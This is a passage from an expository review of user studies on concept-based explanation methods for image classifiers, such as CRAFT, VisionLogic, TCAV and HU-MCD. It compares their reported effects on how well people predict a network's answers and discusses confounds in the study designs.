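A later study conflicts sharply with CRAFT's husky result. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test to compare ACE and CRAFT with their own method. They recruited 531 people online and kept the 465 who passed screening. They adapted the datasets and replaced leaves with otters and beavers.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
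|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control heatmap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

In the earlier study, CRAFT's explanations raised accuracy in the husky task from 62% to 94%. In this study, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 61% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw no explanation.

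Some of the difference may come from the images. In the fox task, people without explanations were right 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the earlier study. The new task was probably much easier, since it would be hard to do so well if the network were wrong about half of the images. Otters and beavers were easier still, with 89% correct without explanations, leaving almost no room for any method to help. But the husky baselines were fairly close, at 62% and 68%, so an easier task can't explain why CRAFT went from a large benefit to none there.

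Who ran the study may also have affected the results. Geng and colleagues reran CRAFT to compare it with their own method, just as Fel and colleagues had rerun ACE. Concept explanations leave many choices to whoever prepares them, such as how many concepts to display and which crops to use, and developers tend to make these choices better for a method they know well. Neither study can rule out this effect, but an independent team could do so by running both methods with the images and displays fixed in advance. Until then, 1.53 is best read as what CRAFT can achieve under favourable conditions.

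VisionLogic's success doesn't settle whether concepts help people more than heatmaps do, either. The method first selects the few activations in the last layer that are enough to reproduce the network's answer. For each one, it uses a heatmap to find a candidate region, blurs that region, and keeps it if the activation then falls below a threshold. Users see the region as a coloured overlay on the photograph, which is more like a heatmap with sharp edges than like CRAFT's collection of crops. The study couldn't show whether the extra steps help, because it had no Grad-CAM group and its only heatmap was the control, which doesn't depend on the network.

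Both studies agree about foxes. Across the two tables, no explanation raised accuracy there by a meaningful amount.

### When people can see the explanation during the test

In the zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues, people who saw per-image concept scores predicted the network's answers much better than those who saw none. Participants could still see these scores while making their predictions, unlike in the study by Colin and colleagues. If all the scores are near zero, people can guess that the network didn't answer "zebra" without understanding anything about stripes.

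Two further results are consistent with this worry. First, participants with per-image scores agreed with one another more about what the network would answer than participants without explanations did. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 in the first group and 0.35 in the second. We would expect this if participants with scores were all reading the answer off the same chart, although a shared and correct understanding would have the same effect.

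The second is that the scores helped less when the network was wrong. For images that it classified as most participants did, per-image scores raised the accuracy of people's predictions from 66% to 84%. For the network's mistakes, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, which wasn't statistically significant. There were only 11 such images, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. But people most need an explanation when the network is wrong, and the fox results suggest the same pattern.

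The study had no heatmap group, but it does support one conclusion from CRAFT's husky task, that a list of concepts for a whole class is less helpful than one that also covers the individual image. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) covered the individual image in its bird explanations by crossing out the names of concepts absent from the photograph and marking the location of any other concept with a dot when the user moved the cursor over it. It compared concepts with heatmaps and with explanations based on typical examples, but all three were mock-ups. Its results can therefore inform how to display a concept explanation, but they can't show whether the output of TCAV or CRAFT would help anyone.

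### Recognising a concept is easier to test

Many user studies test whether people recognise the concepts, which is a weaker requirement than being able to predict what the network will do. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. Participants were right 70% of the time for HU-MCD, the paper's version of MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for the original MCD. They also called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's and 50% of the original MCD's.

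HU-MCD cuts up photographs with the Segment Anything Model, a separate network trained on outlines of objects that people had drawn or checked. Grobrügge and colleagues credit this for the clearer concepts. But part of that clarity comes from the segmentation model rather than the classifier that the concepts are supposed to explain, because a wheel with a neat outline is easier to recognise whether or not the classifier treats wheels as a unit.

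*ConEx* used nearly the same matching test with 58 people. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 people how interpretable concepts were, showing each concept with heatmaps to some participants and without them to others. That design can show whether locating a concept makes it easier to understand, but none of these three studies asked participants to predict a classifier's answers. The fox task suggests that people can recognise concepts and still learn nothing about the network from them.

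Leon Sixt and colleagues set a harder question. They generated images in which they controlled every attribute, trained a biased network on them, and asked people to identify the attributes it relied on. According to Colin and colleagues, neither concept explanations nor edited images that change the network's answer helped people do better than no explanation. This seems to conflict with the original husky result, since both tasks involve finding a bias. One difference is that participants in the husky task only had to predict the network's answers, which they could do by following a hunch about the background that they might not have been able to put into words.

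### Specialists as users

Most of these participants were online workers. Colin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, because the best explanation for a novice might not be the best one for an expert. A botanist doing the leaf task, for example, would already have names for the features of a leaf, so a list of concepts might tell them at once what a novice has to work out from a heatmap.

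In Kim and colleagues' retinopathy case, a doctor could dispute the importance of one type of aneurysm because TCAV had tested it by name. That is an advantage for someone who already knows which signs should matter. But the case involved only one doctor, and Kim and colleagues reported no comparison with heatmaps of the same photographs. A heatmap might have drawn her attention to the same aneurysms, or to a sign nobody had thought to test. Researchers could compare the two methods by giving doctors retinal photographs that the model had graded, some of them wrongly. Half the doctors would see TCAV scores and the other half heatmaps, and the researchers would count how many of the model's errors each group caught.
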